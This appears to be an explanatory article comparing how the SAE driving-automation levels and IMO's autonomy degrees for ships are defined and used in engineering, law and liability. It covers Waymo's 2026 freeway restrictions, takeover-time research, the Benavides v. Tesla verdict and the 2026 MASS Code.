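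The boundary also changes how quickly a person can override the system, although this isn't one of the four tests. Up to Level 3, the feature must disengage as soon as the person asks, but at Levels 4 and 5 it may delay. For example, a car in a tight bend may hand over control gradually, and one in a close convoy may leave the convoy first, because a person might not be able to drive safely with such small gaps. Some vehicles at these levels may have no steering wheel or pedals, only a way to demand a stop.

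A car's level depends more on what the person does than on where they sit. In the 2021 edition, a Level 3 vehicle can have its fallback driver in an office, connected by radio. In Wendling's example, a driverless car is stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. The car is Level 3 if someone in the office steers it around with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the car does the driving.

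### The maker's intention sets the level

SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify a feature's level, because the level depends on the design and on what the maker has told the user to do. An inspector could watch a car pull over safely a thousand times and still not know whether its maker expects it to do so every time or expects the owner to step in when it doesn't.

Poor performance doesn't change the level. A Level 5 feature that meets a road it can't handle is still Level 5. A person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still its fallback. A prototype that its maker intends to be Level 4 is Level 4 during testing, even if a test driver must watch the road and intervene when needed.

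This rule is defensible because drivers need to know in advance whether they may look away, and a maker's commitment makes that clearer than a failure rate would. Levels that changed with every software bug would also be hard to use. But the rule makes the level weak evidence of competence. SAE doesn't claim otherwise, and warns readers against concluding that a feature is "unsafe" because it falls short of a particular level.

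SAE describes the levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". But the list descends from a study of legal consequences, and one of SAE's stated purposes is to help settle the scope of laws and regulations.

Level assignments in the standard are "Nominal, Rather than Ordinal", so the numbers are not supposed to indicate merit, technical sophistication or the order in which products will arrive. The airport shuttle, for example, has a higher number than much more sophisticated cars.

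But the levels do have an order. Each level up to 4 adds one job to those the system had at the level below, and Level 5 removes the operating limits. In describing how it changed the BASt list, SAE mentions providing "a step-wise progression through the levels". It is probably best to treat the levels as ordinal only for the division of work, and otherwise as nominal.

### Waymo's lost freeways

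Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. These taxis match one of SAE's examples of Level 4, a driverless vehicle that carries paying customers within a fixed area. The roads they could use changed three times in 2026.

In May, Waymo stopped using freeways after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). The company updated its software to handle closures better and returned in late July. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the department cited "an imminent hazard to public safety" after Waymo cars again drove into construction zones, and a widely shared video showed a car trying to pass a police traffic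 break.

Waymo then paused freeway rides in the rest of the country too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, by the company's count, reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The cars kept using ordinary streets. They were Level 4 throughout, so a passenger in Phoenix could not have learned from the level why a trip across town might have been much slower in November than in October.

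Strictly, the operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the maker designed the system. A permit can't change the design, so California didn't change the domain when it restricted where Waymo could use its cars. Waymo's own nationwide pause fits SAE's definition better, because SAE accepts that a maker may set the limits partly for business reasons, including managing risk. In practice, either kind of restriction limits where the car will drive.

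The incidents also raise the question of how reliably a system notices that it has reached its limits. The four tests cover only who is responsible for noticing. A Level 4 system should recognise its limits itself. In one of SAE's examples, a car comes upon unannounced roadworks, reports that it can't continue, and waits for a person elsewhere to send it a new path. Waymo's cars drove into the closures instead, and the fallback apparently didn't help because the system hadn't recognised that it needed one.

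Waymo said it would continue testing with trained specialists (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026). Under the design-intent rule, a Waymo car has the same level on a test drive with a specialist ready to take the wheel as it does when empty.

The cars may still be safer than human drivers overall. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure comes from the company and combines all its roads, so it can't establish whether the cars were safe near freeway construction, and neither can their level of automation.

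### How well people perform as the fallback

Level 3 depends on people being able to return to driving at short notice. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly in simulators. Typically, a participant reads or plays a game in an automated car until an alarm sounds, and the researchers measure how long the participant takes to brake, steer or switch the automation off.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. The average was about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 110 kilometres an hour covers roughly 83 metres. But the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from about 0.7 seconds to almost 20 seconds, long enough to travel about 600 metres at the same speed.

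People took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet. Times also varied more between people in conditions where the average was long, which matters because a designer has to allow for nearly every driver, not just the average one. The effect of practice is also a concern, because an owner who gets a first real request after months of uneventful commuting has had no recent practice.

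Studies that use urgent alarms may also underestimate how long people take to resume control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to take over in a simulator at 70 miles an hour, with no emergency and no deadline. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds when they had nothing else to do, and between about 3 and 21 when they had been reading. Some of the slower drivers were presumably taking their time, so these figures don't show that they would have been too slow in an emergency. But they do suggest that people have to hurry when a system allows only a few seconds.

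Drivers can also take hold of the wheel before they understand the traffic. Vogelpohl and colleagues (2018), in *Transitioning to manual driving requires additional time after automation deactivation*, found that people who had just taken over from automation were slower to check their mirrors and speed than people who had been driving all along. Measuring takeover time only until the automation switches off misses this delay. Weaver and DeLucia (2022) reviewed experiments on Level 3 driving and found that doing another task before a takeover made it both slower and worse.

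Research on automation outside cars supports this. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation on the same task. With more automation, people performed better and had less work when the automation worked. When it failed, they performed worse, and they understood the situation less well. The harm seemed most likely to appear when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

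If that result carries over to cars, the trouble would start before Level 3. A Level 2 system already chooses and carries out steering and braking, and its driver has to detect failures without an alarm. Few of the 18 experiments involved driving, so the boundary they suggest is only approximate for cars. But other signs also suggest that people have trouble supervising Level 2 systems. Wendling noted that some Tesla drivers hung a weight on the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checked for their hands, and that some left the driver's seat. The standard treats driver monitoring as mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3, citing the lack of known significant misuse at Level 1.

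### Objections to Level 3, and to having levels at all

Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the 1978 list from which the road levels partly descend, has criticized Level 3. In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (2019), he and Toshiyuki Inagaki object that Level 3 relies on the person to respond appropriately. People sometimes won't, and the definition doesn't require the car to act when they don't. Inagaki and Sheridan used probability models to compare alternatives, including giving the car the authority to act when the driver fails to.

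If a large fleet asked people to take over 10 million times a year, and 999 in every 1,000 responded in time, 10,000 requests would not be answered in time. These numbers are invented, but no plausible training or alarm would prevent every failure.

Wendling defends the standard by arguing that a Level 3 car must handle every safety-critical and time-critical situation itself before it hands over, so the person should never have to take over in an emergency. This answers much of the objection, but it also makes Level 3 nearly as demanding as Level 4. A car that can handle all those situations might also be able to find somewhere to stop.

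The other reply is that many cars have a backup for an unresponsive driver, such as stopping in their lane with the hazard lights on. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy, but leaves it out of the levels because it is a function of the vehicle and not of the driving system. So a car that stops in its lane when the driver doesn't respond and a car whose driving system switches off can both be Level 3. Inagaki and Sheridan seem to be right that the level omits something a buyer would want to know.

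In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe object to the whole list of levels. They argue that it presents progress as a series of steps towards a car that needs nobody, and draws attention away from the roads, maps, rules and people that every such car depends on. In their view, asking where a car works and what has to be in place is more useful than asking how automated it is.

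SAE can reply that it already concedes much of this in the standard. It denies that higher levels are better, requires the operating limits to be stated alongside the level, and avoids the word "autonomous" partly because it hides a vehicle's dependence on outside help. Eley, King and colleagues make a broader defence in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), which describes how the standard began with technical vocabulary and gradually took in human roles, fleet operations and remote assistance centres. Wendling argues more bluntly that the levels are a convention that could have been different, and that without them the critics wouldn't have had the language to make their case.

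That is fair for engineers, but less convincing for everyone else, who mostly see the levels as a coloured chart. Wendling described J3016 as an engineering standard "not really aimed at the general public", but its guiding principles include being useful in the media and public discourse. The committee tried to turn the levels into a graphic for the window stickers on new cars, and gave up. Its designers could draw steering and speed control, but they found no correct way to draw watching the road and responding to it, which is the job that separates Level 2 from Level 3.

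## Cars: how law and liability used the levels

The part of driving that matters most in law is watching the road and responding to it. A driver who is required to watch the road can be blamed for failing to do so. Once a system has taken over that job, lawmakers have to decide whether the person in the seat, the owner or the manufacturer is responsible when it misses a red light.

J3016 leaves that decision to lawmakers, since SAE describes its levels as technical rather than legal. Germany, Britain and several US states have each made it, and their rules only partly match the SAE levels.

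### Germany: a duty to take back the wheel

In 2017 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow "highly or fully automated" driving functions. The act took these terms from the top two categories in BASt's study of the law and did not use SAE's numbers.

While such a function is on, the driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to resume control without delay. They must resume control when the system signals them to, or when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the function no longer exist. Whoever switches the function on is still legally the driver.

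The duty to notice obvious circumstances is stricter on drivers than anything in J3016, under which a Level 3 system must detect for itself that it is leaving its operating limits. If a function works only in clear weather and the car enters thick fog without asking the driver to take over, J3016 treats this as a failure of the system. Under the German rule, a court could also ask whether a driver reading a newspaper should have noticed the fog. The Act doesn't specify how often the driver must look up.

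A 2021 amendment to German law allowed cars with no driver within approved operating areas and created the role of *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor. *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary that compares legal roles across countries, describes the supervisor as a natural person who can approve certain manoeuvres or switch off the automated function without continuously driving. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, the car might propose crossing a solid line and the supervisor might approve. The law defines the role by these powers, so the supervisor may be in the vehicle or elsewhere.

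These distinctions matter less to an injured pedestrian. German law made a vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it at their own expense and for their own benefit, liable for most injuries it causes, regardless of fault. The 2017 amendment kept that rule and doubled the maximum payout for crashes caused by automated functions. The keeper's insurer can therefore pay the victim first, then pursue the manufacturer if the system was defective.

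### Britain: a test instead of a scale

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a two-part "self-driving test" instead of ranking vehicles. A vehicle passes if it was designed or adapted so that a feature lets it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally in particular places and circumstances.

Under J3016, a car's level depends on what its maker intended. The British test depends partly on how the car drives, so a prototype that repeatedly hits the kerb would fail whatever its maker intended. A Level 2 car also fails, however well it drives, because it needs a driver to monitor it, and a vehicle doesn't travel autonomously under the test if someone is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention".

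Each authorised feature has one of two modes. A user-in-charge feature needs a person in the vehicle who is in a position to take control. SHMA, a law firm, quotes the official explanation that such a feature can drive itself for only part of a journey. A no-user-in-charge feature needs nobody at the controls, but a licensed operator must oversee the trip. SAE's Level 4 includes features of both kinds. For example, a motorway feature that can always stop safely, but leaves the rest of the trip to a person, is Level 4 under J3016 and would probably be a user-in-charge feature in Britain.

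Under UK law, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives itself. The law otherwise treats that person as the driver, so they can still commit an offence by being drunk, leaving the car parked illegally or switching the feature on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state.

The immunity can end after a "transition demand", the car's request that the user take control within a set time. If that time were 10 seconds, it would work like this:

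| When the car commits the offence | Is the user-in-charge immune? |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds after the demand | Yes, because the car must still be driving safely and legally |
| 15 seconds after the demand, with the user still reading | Normally no |
| 15 seconds after the demand, because the car failed in its duty to deal safely with an unresponsive user | Yes |

The last row covers the driver who doesn't respond, the gap that Inagaki and Sheridan found in Level 3. In Britain, ministers must write requirements designed to make the car handle this safely, and a breach of those requirements can restore the user's immunity.

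Responsibility for the driving passes to a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", which is generally responsible for making sure that the vehicle continues to pass the test. This duty is regulatory and doesn't make the company the driver. Ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorisation after a single traffic infraction. A separate 2018 law deals with compensation. The law firm Taylor Wessing calls its approach a "single insurer" model because one policy covers both the driver and any victim of a crash that the automated vehicle causes.

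The authorisation scheme in the UK Parliament's Act is not yet in force (the revised text still lists it as "prospective"), so no British court has had the chance to apply the new immunity to an authorised car.

### American states: SAE's words, different operators

Several American states borrowed SAE terms such as "automated driving system" and "dynamic driving task", which means the real-time work of driving. This gave them a common vocabulary, but they still disagreed about who operates the car. *Automated Driving Roles* gives these rules:

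| State | Who is the operator when the system is driving? |
|---|---|
| California | The person in the driver's seat or, if it is empty, the person who caused the system to engage |
| Nevada | The person who caused the system to engage, whether or not they are in the car |
| Florida | The system, for judging compliance with traffic law |
| Texas | The system, including for judging compliance with traffic law |

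Suppose an employee in an office starts an empty car, which then runs a red light. The operator is the employee in Nevada but the software in Texas. Since software can't pay a fine, the ticket generally goes to the vehicle's owner or to the company with permission to run the service.

Laws that borrow SAE's terms can change their meaning. SAE counts a Level 3 feature as an automated driving system even though a person performs the fallback. Texas's original 2017 law required the system to perform the fallback too, which excluded Level 3. Florida's definition required only that the system do all the driving.

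These rules mostly determine who has broken traffic law. Someone hurt in a crash usually still has to rely on ordinary negligence or product-liability law, where a court can examine the car's design and the conduct of the person in it.

California has gone further and used the level numbers themselves in its permit rules for autonomous vehicles, which have covered SAE Levels 3 to 5 but not Level 2. Whether a manufacturer needs a permit there can therefore depend on whether it chooses Level 2 or Level 3.

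Federal law has not replaced these state rules. In 2016 NHTSA treated Google's software as the driver of a proposed car with no human controls, but limited that interpretation to that design. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026 that would expand NHTSA's authority and aim to replace the patchwork of state rules with a clearer federal framework.

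### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems. They have similar content but follow different legal routes.

One is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. It doesn't change any country's law by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each participating country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must give notice if it decides it can't.

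The other is draft Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement between countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new framework would enter into force in roughly a month, but that was too early for Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on July 30 and gave them six months to object, so it was still pending in early December 2026. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object. Officials and industry representatives had nevertheless begun workshops in October on how to apply both texts (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

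Both texts require a manufacturer to have an audited system for managing safety and to monitor its vehicles after sale, rather than relying mainly on a fixed driving test. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to Sidley, it must describe the system's operating limits as well, including where the system works, on which kinds of road and in what weather. An SAE level alone gives none of this information.

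The UN rules also differ from J3016 on remote operation. Under J3016, a Level 3 car's fallback user can sit in an office, but the UN rules require that person to be in the vehicle.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance, including systems that steer the car while the driver watches. Cars that do all the driving come under a separate regulation, so the rules divide where SAE separates Level 2 from Level 3. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW was the first manufacturer in Germany to win approval under Regulation No 171 for a "hands-off" system, which tracks the driver's eyes.

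### Why a manufacturer might prefer Level 2

Because a system's level depends on what its manufacturer intends, a manufacturer can keep a very capable system at Level 2 by requiring the driver to supervise it. The driver then has a duty to catch the system's mistakes, and after a crash the manufacturer can argue that the driver failed to do so. The manufacturer may also avoid needing a California permit or, in countries that adopt the new UN rules, having to present a safety case for an automated driving system.

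The incentive can be strong even when the system rarely fails. Suppose a fleet's systems make 1,000 dangerous mistakes a year and attentive drivers catch 990 of them. The manufacturer can blame the drivers, at least in part, for the 10 crashes that remain. If it moves the same system to Level 3 and tells drivers that they may read, perhaps all 1,000 mistakes become crashes, and the drivers will be much harder to blame.

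The example also shows that Level 2 can be an honest choice, because if drivers do catch 990 out of 1,000 mistakes, the system needs them. The choice is harder to defend when the manufacturer relies on the driver's attention in court but designs or advertises the car in ways that discourage it. Britain's Act addresses the advertising by prohibiting certain marketing terms for vehicles that are not authorised as automated, as Slaughter and May explain.

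A Level 2 manufacturer gives up the ability to tell buyers that they can stop watching the road, but it may still profit from buyers who believe they can.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot was a Level 2 feature, so McGee was supposed to be watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

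Tesla blamed McGee because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Blaming the driver had worked before. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. But Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had not agreed to supervise the car.

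The judge dismissed the manufacturing-defect and negligent-misrepresentation claims before the trial, according to WSHB, a law firm that defends such cases. The claim that Autopilot's design was defective went to the jury. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs' two main arguments about the design were that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and had not done enough to make sure drivers paid attention.

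The plaintiffs argued in effect that a safe design would have enforced Autopilot's operating limits, and that a manufacturer relying on a human to supervise had to check that the human was doing so. J3016 asks manufacturers to state a feature's operating limits but doesn't require the car to enforce them. The jury could accept both arguments without deciding that Autopilot was really Level 3.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the amounts that Tesla had to pay:

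| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, shared between them | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

The driver's duty to watch partly protected Tesla, which owed $42.6 million in compensation, a third of the total of about $129 million. But the split of fault didn't reduce the punitive damages, which were for Tesla's own conduct and made up more than four-fifths of what it owed. Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jury's instructions defined gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it amounted to conscious disregard for other people's safety.

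Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The case then went to a federal appeals court, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (凤凰网科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, 2026). If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share, the total would fall to about $170 million, still nearly three times the $60 million settlement Tesla had refused (Fortune, 2025).

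One jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and the appeal could still change this one. Stempel (2026) reported that many similar lawsuits against Tesla were settled or dismissed before trial. For now, the case is good evidence that a Level 2 label can reduce a manufacturer's share of the blame without necessarily removing it.

### Accepting responsibility at Level 3

Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature, in Germany in 2022, and publicly accepted responsibility for crashes that the system caused while it was driving. A driver who ignored a request to take over could still be at fault.

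Mercedes limited its risk by restricting where and how fast Drive Pilot could be used. At first the feature worked only on suitable stretches of German motorway and at no more than 60 kilometres an hour, so the company was responsible for a small and fairly predictable part of driving. Autopilot could operate on a much wider range of roads, but the driver was responsible for watching the road.

The promise probably changed less for victims than for drivers. German victims could already claim from the keeper's insurer, and manufacturers were already liable for injuries caused by defective products. The promise gave drivers some assurance that the company would not blame them for looking away when it had told them they could.

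### Did liability shape the levels?

Not every step up the SAE scale moves responsibility from the person to the manufacturer, so the scale does not simply encode liability. The steps from Level 0 to Level 2 do not shift responsibility by definition, because the driver must watch the road throughout. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 removes the operating limits but does not change what the person has to do. Only the steps from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 change whether a person must watch or be ready to take over, and the BASt study had already drawn both of those lines in 2012 to answer a legal question.

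Liability therefore shaped the middle of the scale. California's permit rules later adopted the scale's numbers, and several states adopted its vocabulary. The scale had less influence where lawmakers wrote detailed rules of their own. Britain, for example, kept the line between Levels 2 and 3 but replaced the line between Levels 3 and 4 with a test of whether the vehicle needs a user-in-charge.

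## Ships: where the crew is, and who remains master

Self-driving cars forced lawmakers to decide who counted as the driver. Ships raise the same question about a whole crew, because shipping treaties give duties to particular people on the assumption that they are on board. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, every ship must be in the charge of a master, who has overall command, and qualified officers. The international collision regulations require every ship to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing at all times. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) requires ships to carry a document that sets the minimum crew they need to sail safely.

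Technical rules are based on the same assumption. Classification societies write these rules and inspect ships against them, and the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) coordinates their work. In 2017 IACS searched its own resolutions for anything that could block a crewless ship. It found 191 that required people on board, not counting the common rules on hull structure, according to its *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)*.

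The reasons for this are practical. A car that breaks down can usually wait at the roadside for a tow truck. A cargo ship may be a day or more from help when its engine fails, its cargo comes loose or a fire starts. Someone ashore can steer the ship by radio but can't repair a leaking pump.

### Four degrees for reading treaties

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the United Nations agency that writes most of the rules for international shipping. In May 2018 its Maritime Safety Committee endorsed a framework for checking how existing treaties would apply to ships that needed fewer people or none. Governments volunteered to review the treaties and asked whether each provision applied to such ships, whether it would prevent them from operating, and whether it needed clarifying.

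The answers depended on what kind of ship the reviewers had in mind. IMO (2018) therefore defined a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree", and listed four degrees of autonomy. IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, a background page, describes them more fully. In summary:

| Degree | Who controls the ship | Seafarers on board? |
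|---|---|---|
| One: automated processes and decision support | Seafarers on board, though some operations may at times run unsupervised | Yes, ready to take control |
| Two: remotely controlled, with seafarers | People at another location | Yes, available to take control |
| Three: remotely controlled, without seafarers | People at another location | No |
| Four: fully autonomous | The ship's own operating system | Not specified |

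These degrees suited the task because whether a crew is on board determines how a ship can comply with a rule, even if two ships run identical software. One of the first provisions IMO used to test the method was a SOLAS rule requiring every ship to have plans for recovering people from the water. The crew of a Degree Two ship can haul a survivor aboard, but a Degree Three ship has no crew on board, so it needs equipment that works without one.

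The committees finished reviewing the safety and liability treaties in 2021 and the treaty on port formalities in 2022. They found that at Degrees Three and Four it was unclear who counted as the "master", the "crew" or the "responsible person", and whether someone steering from an office was a seafarer. IMO's Legal Committee added that "fault", "negligence" and "intention" needed more thought where autonomous technology had caused the harm.

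### Why the degrees are not a ladder

IMO listed the degrees "non-hierarchically" and noted that a ship could operate at more than one of them during a single voyage. But the degrees are numbered, like the SAE levels, so they look like a ranking.

Moving from Degree One to Degree Two shifts control ashore without automating any more of the work. Moving from Two to Three only takes the seafarers off the ship. Only Degree Four requires software to make the decisions, and its definition leaves open whether anyone is on board.

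Suppose software on a large container ship plans the route, tracks other vessels and changes course to avoid them, while officers on the bridge watch and can step in. The ship is at Degree One. Now suppose a small barge has nobody on board, and a person in an office steers it with a joystick and a video feed. The barge is at Degree Three, although its software decides nothing.

Lloyd's Register, a classification society based in London, had already published a scale in 2016 that would reverse this order. Its seven levels, AL0 to AL6, grade decisions and supervision. At AL0 people do everything. At AL1 software advises them using data from the ship, and at AL2 the data can also come from ashore. From AL3 upwards the system makes more of the decisions, with a person actively involved at AL3, a supervisor who can overrule important decisions at AL4, only rare supervision at AL5 and none at AL6.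 The container ship would be at about AL4 and the barge near the bottom.

The Lloyd's Register scale is closer to Sheridan and Verplank's list and is a better guide to how much the software decides. It would have been less useful for the treaty review, because an AL4 ship might or might not have anyone on board to fight a fire.

IACS suggested a way around this choice in *Regulatory Scoping Exercise for the Use of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2021), a submission to the Maritime Safety Committee. The submission noted that governments in the review had developed their own assumptions and interpretations, and it recommended re-evaluating the degrees with a focus on functions. IMO would then write requirements for each function in which software replaced a person or a person ashore replaced one on board. The container ship's collision avoidance could count as autonomous without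 anyone classifying the whole ship.

IACS also proposed that a definition of autonomy start from how people and machines share four phases of a task: becoming aware of the situation, analysing the alternatives, deciding and acting. It advised against amending existing regulations on a large scale for autonomous ships, since most of the world's fleet would remain conventional for a long time. It preferred a new SOLAS chapter supported by a separate code.

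### A code without degrees

The Maritime Safety Committee adopted such a code, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). It applies to cargo ships and excludes warships. It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. The committee is due to set up a working group at its December 2026 session on how to learn from ships that use the Code (IMO, 2026). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to enter into force in January 2032.

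The Code does not use the four degrees. None of its 44 definitions sets out degrees or levels of autonomy, and neither do its operative chapters, certificate forms or annexes. Only the phrase "to a varying degree" survives, in the definition of a MASS. Some trade reports wrongly state that the Code uses the four degrees. Two articles from gCaptain, a shipping news site, reported that the Code "covers four degrees of autonomy" and that the framework "defines four levels of autonomy".

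The mistake is understandable, because in 2021 IMO was still planning a code "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy". Haynes Boone's *Slow steaming to a mandatory international MASS Code* reports that the drafting group later had to consider, if time allowed, whether to amend the degrees. IACS reports that by June 2023 the Maritime Safety Committee had agreed on other working terms, including "modes of operation" and "operational envelope". The final text relies on these terms.

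Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, welcomes the change. She argues that degrees make autonomy look more fixed and hierarchical than it is. On a ship, one function may be autonomous, another may be remotely operated, and a third may still need people on board. This arrangement may change with the weather, the traffic or the quality of the radio link.

The crew is still the reference point, however. Under the Code, a ship is a MASS only if its technology augments or replaces functions that people on board would otherwise perform or control. An ordinary autopilot probably wouldn't qualify a ship, but software that took over the officers' job of avoiding collisions would.

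IMO's Code calls processes or equipment "autonomous" if, under specified conditions, they can "determine control action(s) without human intervention". It defines a control action as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing an action. These are the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues' model, in the same order, but the Code doesn't assign a level of automation to each. Because the definition joins the stages with "or", a system that only gathers and analyses information could count as autonomous if it did so without a person.

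### A table instead of a number

A ship has one or more modes of operation instead of a degree of autonomy. A mode describes whether functions are autonomous or remotely operated, and whether people are on board. For each mode, the ship's documents must identify who or what performs each function and who or what supervises it (software can do either), where they are, and which other people and systems take part.

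The model certificate sets this out in a table, with a part for each phase of the voyage and rows for each function and mode. A row for collision avoidance might read "software, on board" under performance and "remote operator, shore centre" under supervision, whereas a single degree of autonomy could not record both.

This precision makes the description long. A ship with ten functions, four voyage phases and two modes for each function would need 80 rows. An engineer approving the ship could manage that, but a harbour official deciding whether to let it in might still ask for a summary. NASA's engineers had the same difficulty when they gave each function of a spacecraft its own level. Even Shahbakhsh, who wants to drop the degrees, expects the industry to need a more detailed way to describe levels of human involvement.

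A carmaker chooses its car's SAE level, but a shipowner can't certify their own ship. The country where the ship is registered (the flag state), or an organisation it recognises, issues the certificate after inspections and tests. To be approved, the ship must be as safe as a conventional one. The certificate lapses if the ship is re-registered in another country.

### When something stops working

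The Code separates a ship's limits from those of its parts. Each autonomous or remotely operated system has an operational design domain, the car industry's term for a feature's operating limits. For example, a camera system might work only in a certain visibility. The whole ship has an operational envelope, which describes what it can do and under what limits, including its area, the weather, the traffic, its radio coverage and how people and software divide the work.

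When fog blocks the cameras' view, the cameras are outside their design domain, but the ship may still be within its envelope if radar can do the same job. IMO calls this a degraded state. Each system should be able to detect whether it is within its own domain, which Waymo's cars apparently could not do at the freeway closures.

A ship that can't stay within its envelope should enter a fallback state that its designers have chosen and tested in advance. The Code doesn't prescribe a particular one. Stopping is the obvious choice for a car, but a ship that stops its engine drifts with the wind and current, perhaps towards rocks. Holding position might be safe in open water but dangerous in a busy channel. A ship may therefore have several fallback states, and more than one must be available at any time if its risks require it. If these fail, the operators turn to a contingency plan.

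### The master and the manning document

Every maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) must have a human master at all times, whatever its mode of operation. The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre, and must have the means to intervene when necessary. Several people may serve as master during a voyage, but only one at a time. Software may steer the ship and supervise other software, but it can't be the master.

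A ship's degree no longer depends on whether anyone is on board, but if crew or other people are on board, the master should be too. A Degree Two ship could still sail with seafarers on board and an operator steering it from ashore, but its master would have to travel with it.

This rule doesn't fit rescues well. Under the Code, a ship with no one aboard should be able to help people in distress and give anyone it picks up a way to contact the remote centre. Once survivors are aboard, they are "persons on board", so the Code, read literally, requires the master to be on the ship too, even though the master may be 200 miles away. The drafters presumably didn't intend this, but the text makes no exception for survivors.

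The Code also keeps the requirement for a ship to have a minimum safe manning document, and it requires a remote operations centre to have one for each ship it operates. These documents list the necessary posts and whether crew on board or remote operators fill them, so even a ship with no one on board needs one. A centre that runs several ships also needs a plan for sharing watches and other tasks, and every flag state involved must approve it. If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the flag state may have to review the approval.

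Remote operators must be qualified to at least the international standard for seafarers. A flag state may treat the remote centre as directly connected to the ship's bridge, so that an officer at the centre can legally keep watch under existing rules. The Code also requires ships to comply with the collision regulations, but does not specify whether cameras and microphones satisfy the requirement for a lookout by sight and hearing.

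### One voyage in five phases

An invented coastal cargo ship shows how these rules work together. It has approval to cross open water with nobody on board and carries two independent radio links to a remote centre. The approval requires at least one link to be working whenever nobody is aboard.

| Phase | Who steers and avoids collisions | Who supervises | Where the master is | Closest 2018 degree |
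|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving port | Officers on board | Master | On board | One |
| Coastal waters | Operator ashore | Master | Remote centre | Three |
| Open sea | Software | Operator ashore | Remote centre | Four |
| Both links lost | Software | Nobody | Remote centre | Four |
| Entering port | Officers on board | Master | On board | One |

Outside the harbour, a boat collects the crew, and a second master at the remote centre takes command. This master needs enough time to learn the ship's condition and surroundings before accepting responsibility. Only one place can have control at a time, and displays on the ship and ashore must both show which one.

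In open water, the operator switches to autonomous navigation. The software follows a voyage plan that the master has approved. It can change course on its own to avoid another vessel, within preset limits, but it must alert the master if conditions require it to leave the plan. The master must also approve any change to the plan.

Even in this phase, no single degree describes the whole ship. If smoke appears in the engine room, the operator ashore might decide whether to release the extinguishing gas. Navigation would then be at Degree Four and firefighting at Degree Three.

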